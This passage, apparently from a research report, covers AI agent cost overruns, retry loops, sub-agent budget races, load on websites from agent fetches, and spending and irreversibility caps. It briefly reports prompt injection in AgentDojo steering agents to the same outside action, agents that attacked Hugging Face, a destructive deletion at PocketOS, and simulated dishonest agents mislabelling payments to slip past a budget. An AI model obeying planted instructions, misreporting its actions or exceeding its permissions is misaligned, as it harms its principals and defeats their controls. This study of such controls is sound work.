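A second rater labelled the entries without seeing Khan's labels. Each entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a feature request or a maintainer's statement. The two raters agreed 89.4% of the time, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement is about 35%, so kappa is (0.894 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35), or 0.837. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

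This is a good result, but it doesn't directly support the figure of 63. Under the four labels, 82 of the 110 entries are bugs. Khan picked out the 63 confirmed incidents with a separate grouping, which nobody can reconstruct from the published labels alone.

Khan also sorted the entries by what caused the cost.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users can't see properly | 22 | 9 |
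| Growing context (the text sent to the model) | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| Missing or broken budget limits | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that the software silently drops | 6 | 3 |
| Costly images and other media | 6 | 2 |

Agreement on these eight mechanisms was much weaker, with a kappa of 0.44, partly because one incident can involve several of them. Khan calls the sorting exploratory and says in one passage that no second rater checked it, which contradicts the reported kappa. The order of the table is therefore only roughly reliable, and the exact counts are less so.

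Khan warns that the catalogue can't show how common overspending is, because Khan chose projects partly for their cost problems. The catalogue also leaves out closed products such as Cursor. As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular projects chosen without budget keywords and found similar reports in 12 of them. But only one person coded those reports, and the count doesn't reflect how many of each project's users had trouble.

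One user reported the largest documented loss, about $2,150. Another lost $235 in four days when Claude Code got stuck repeatedly compacting its conversation. Both sums are smaller than the $6,531 Amazon first charged for the DN42 scan, and the people running the agents lost the money, rather than strangers.

### A retry loop

In one entry, from the framework LangGraph, an agent gets an error and keeps retrying. Each new call to the model includes the history of earlier attempts, so it costs more than the last one. In Khan's reproduction, the loop made eight calls and cost $0.0054.

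If the first call sends p tokens and each retry sends g more than the call before it, n calls send np + gn(n − 1)/2 tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. Khan's test software adds 60 tokens per step, which comes to 1,680 extra tokens over eight calls and about 30 million over 1,000. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the extra text would cost a sixth of a cent for eight calls and $30 for 1,000.

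The agent retries to finish its task, but once the same error has come back several times, further attempts achieve nothing, so the loss comes from carelessness. A bigger budget would make the loss worse because the loop could run for longer, whereas if the agent were competing for money, we would expect a bigger budget to reduce the harm.

Developers often try to stop such loops by limiting the number of steps. Khan tested how well a step limit could replace a spending cap of $0.0054. With the same limit of 20 steps, the LangGraph agent spent $0.0064 running on GPT-4o mini and $0.0476 running on Claude Haiku 4.5, nearly nine times the cap. Limiting steps doesn't reliably limit cost, because the cost of a step depends on the model's price and the length of its output.

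### Three sub-agents and one balance

Eleven entries involve an agent that hands parts of its work to several sub-agents. Khan reproduced a typical fault with three sub-agents that share a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent:

1. Each sub-agent checks the balance before calling the model. Nobody has recorded any spending yet, so all three see the full 60 units.
2. Each estimates that its call will cost up to 31 units. That fits within the balance, so all three go ahead.
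3. The calls cost 23 units each. The sub-agents record this only after the replies arrive, by which time they have spent 69 units between them.

Programmers call this a race. The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve the money it may need. The first reserves 31 units, which leaves 29, and the other two are refused. Another remedy is to give each sub-agent a separate share, like the fenced GPU quotas in the theoretical example.

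| Version | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares of 20 | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares of 33 | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Khan set the model to behave almost identically every time, so the result of 30 out of 30 shows that the fault exists but not how often it occurs in practice. The version without a lock overspends whenever three calls together cost more than the budget. With a budget of 70 units it would never overspend, although the code would be just as faulty.

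The slack test could therefore give the wrong answer here. Overspending disappears when the budget grows, as it would under competition, yet the sub-agents do the same thing with a budget of 60 units as with 70. The shrinking lake in Rehm's simulation posed the same problem. An investigator looking for competition has to check whether the agents' choices change with the budget, as well as whether their total spending exceeds it.

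In the faulty version, the extra money paid for two more calls. But each sub-agent relied on an out-of-date balance, and a correct counter would have stopped two of them. A shortage of money didn't prompt any of them to go ahead.

Khan prefers to fix this with a package for the programming language Rust that stops code with this fault from compiling. An ordinary locked counter in Python prevented overspending just as well, as long as the programmer remembered the lock. Both methods can allow less spending than the budget permits. Two calls would have cost 46 units, which was within the budget, but the lock allowed only one because it reserved more than a call turned out to cost.

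### Load on other people's servers

Automated visitors to websites include crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for search indexes or model training, and agents, which fetch a page because a user has asked for something. Most statistics mix the two. According to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, programs made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for obtaining websites' consent and paying them for automated access, cites this figure but cautions that it doesn't isolate agents.

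The figures that name particular programs are mostly about crawlers. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), which also draws on Cloudflare's data, requests from OpenAI's crawler GPTBot rose by 147% between July 2024 and July 2025. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor that Google sent to a site. The ratio was 1,700 to one for OpenAI and 73,000 to one for Anthropic. Site owners therefore pay to serve these crawlers and get very few readers in return.

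Page counts can also understate the load from bots. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wikimedia Foundation finding that AI crawlers favour rarely read pages. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in regional stores, but requests for rarely read ones go through to its main data centres. The paper also cites Wikimedia figures in which bots account for about 35% of page views and over 65% of the most resource-intensive requests. At those rates, a bot would cause more than three times as many of these requests per page view as a person.

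Small organisations have less spare capacity. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes a tool that finds heavy automated users in a server's records and lists them for blocking. The Community Science Institute, which publishes its data for anyone to use, needed the tool because AI crawlers were slowing its server for human visitors. Even well-behaved crawlers can cause this slowdown in large enough numbers. The tool's estimates suggest that blocking can often cut traffic by 90% to 95%.

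Agents' share of the traffic is smaller but has grown quickly. Chen and colleagues cite Cloudflare's finding that fetches prompted by users' questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold during 2025. Fastly, which runs a similar network, found that by mid-2025 such fetches made up about a fifth of the AI bot traffic it observed.

Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues put test pages on two websites of their own. They asked search agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about the pages and recorded every request.

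| What the sites recorded for one question | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of requests (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests when the server reports a temporary error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Requests when the page is missing or forbidden | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Redirects followed in an endless loop | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

A busy server can send a Retry-After header, which specifies how long a client should wait before trying again. Chen and colleagues attached a ten-second wait to two kinds of error, and none of the three agents waited and then retried. OpenAI's agent retried too soon after one error and gave up after the other. Anthropic's gave up after both, which avoids further load on the server but leaves the user without an answer. xAI's sent its usual batch of overlapping requests.

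Only Anthropic's agent requested robots.txt. The test sites' files allowed everything, so the experiment shows which agents check the rules but not whether they would obey a ban. All these behaviors probably come from each company's page-fetching software rather than from choices the language model makes each time.

### When extra requests slow other people down

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, queueing theory gives the average time a request spends at the server as 1 ÷ (100 − λ) seconds, where λ is the number of requests that arrive each second. When people send 80 requests a second, the average is 50 milliseconds.

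Agents then start asking three questions a second. If each question takes one request, the average rises to 59 milliseconds. If each takes six, the server receives 98 requests a second and the average rises to 500 milliseconds. On a server that could handle 1,000 requests a second, nobody would notice either change.

The delay in this example is an unintended side effect. The first 9 milliseconds come from competition, because the agents use server time to get pages they need for their answers. The other 441 milliseconds also come from competition if the extra requests make answers faster or more reliable, but they come from carelessness if the requests add nothing. Chen and colleagues couldn't see what xAI did with the extra copies, and they didn't measure delays to other visitors.

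One clear case of waste was xAI's agent, which downloaded whole pages but used only the first half megabyte of each. At six requests per question for a 2-megabyte page, the site would send 12 megabytes for an answer that draws on half a megabyte.

Agents can also reduce load on websites. The services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep pages they have fetched for one user and answer other users' questions from the same copy, but that copy may be out of date. When Chen and colleagues changed a page, OpenAI's agent began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while the other two could give outdated ones for a day or more.

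Many open-source projects depend on volunteer maintainers to review proposed code changes, and their time is harder to expand than server capacity. For example, a maintainer with five hours a week could do 15 reviews of 20 minutes each. If people sent 12 proposals that week and agents sent another 10, seven would go unreviewed. Useful proposals from agents would compete with people's proposals for the maintainer's time, while useless ones would waste it. If an agent's operator pays only a few cents per proposal, the operator has little financial reason to check that each one is worth 20 minutes of the maintainer's time.

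### Caps on spending and on risk

A spending cap limits the loss whether an agent overspends through carelessness or because the money helps its task. It also works when the agent ignores it, whereas the reminders that reduced forbidden shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* depend on the agent following them. But a cap does little for the owner of a website the agent visits, except by ending the run sooner.

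Caps also have to take effect before the money is spent. Microsoft points out in a post about controlling agent costs that a monthly cap acts on a total known only after the spending has happened. Checking after every call is better, but Khan found that it still lets through the call that breaks the limit. With Claude Haiku 4.5, spending reached 168% of the cap under two tools of this kind.

Reserving money before each call avoids this but leaves some of the budget unused. In one of Khan's trials, with 40 tasks and a $0.05 cap, the Rust package completed 22 tasks and refused 18, although it had spent only $0.0404. A cap also depends on accurate metering. When Khan simulated a model provider that reported only half of what it charged, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget.

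When there are many agents, a cap on each one may not protect the principal. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerated $250,000 a day in losses it couldn't recover by cancelling or reselling. The agents ordinarily bought at different times, but a price alert gave them all a reason to buy at once.

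Every order was within its agent's limit, but the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, losses reached 48 times the same tolerance. Each order helps one agent's task but uses up some of the risk the company can bear, so the agents compete with one another even though none of them can see the total.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose an "irreversibility budget", a shared account of possible losses. Before an order goes out, the system reserves 52% of the order's value, a cautious estimate of what the company might fail to recover. A $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget, and 32 such orders nearly exhaust it. The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so it would expect to lose about $120,000 on those 32 orders, or 48% of the loss it will tolerate. The simulation gave the same figure, and the company stayed within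 its tolerance in all 300 runs.

However, the budget let through only 14% of the orders prompted by the alert, and once it ran out, even routine orders had to wait until it was replenished.

The weak point is the price put on each action. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When dishonest agents got final payments labelled as refundable, the share rose to 77%. Charges can also fail even when they are right for each order separately. If the price alert also makes goods hard to resell, the company might recover only 25% of an order's value. A $15,000 order then loses $11,250 on average, more than the $7,800 reserved for it. In this scenario, the company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs.

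Such shared causes seem realistic. In recorded runs from the benchmark AgentDojo, a single planted instruction led 84% of agents, on average, to take the same kind of outside action, even though their users had given them different tasks. Shared messages had a similar effect on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider pricing that accounts for shared causes to be the main unsolved problem.

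### Budgets do not grant permission

A budget limits how much an agent can do but doesn't determine which actions it may take. Agent libOS (Zhang, 2026) is software that sits between an agent and the systems it acts on, and it checks permissions and budget separately. It allows an operation only if the agent has the right to perform it, the operation falls within any limits set for the task, a rule or a person approves it, and the budget covers it. Neither money left in the budget nor a person's approval can make up for a missing right.

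In Zhang's own tests, the software completed all 33 prepared tasks. There were 119 checks for unauthorised effects and 119 for wrongful refusals, and they found none of either. Zhang doesn't present these results as rates for ordinary use.

No reasonable spending cap would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because sending the command cost almost nothing, but a token with narrower permissions would have. In the purchasing simulation, however, every agent had permission to place its order, so only a shared budget could stop the total from growing too large.

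Some careless acts pass both checks, such as overwriting a colleague's file in a folder that the agent is allowed to edit. An irreversibility budget could count that loss against the agent, but only if somebody had already assigned the file a value.
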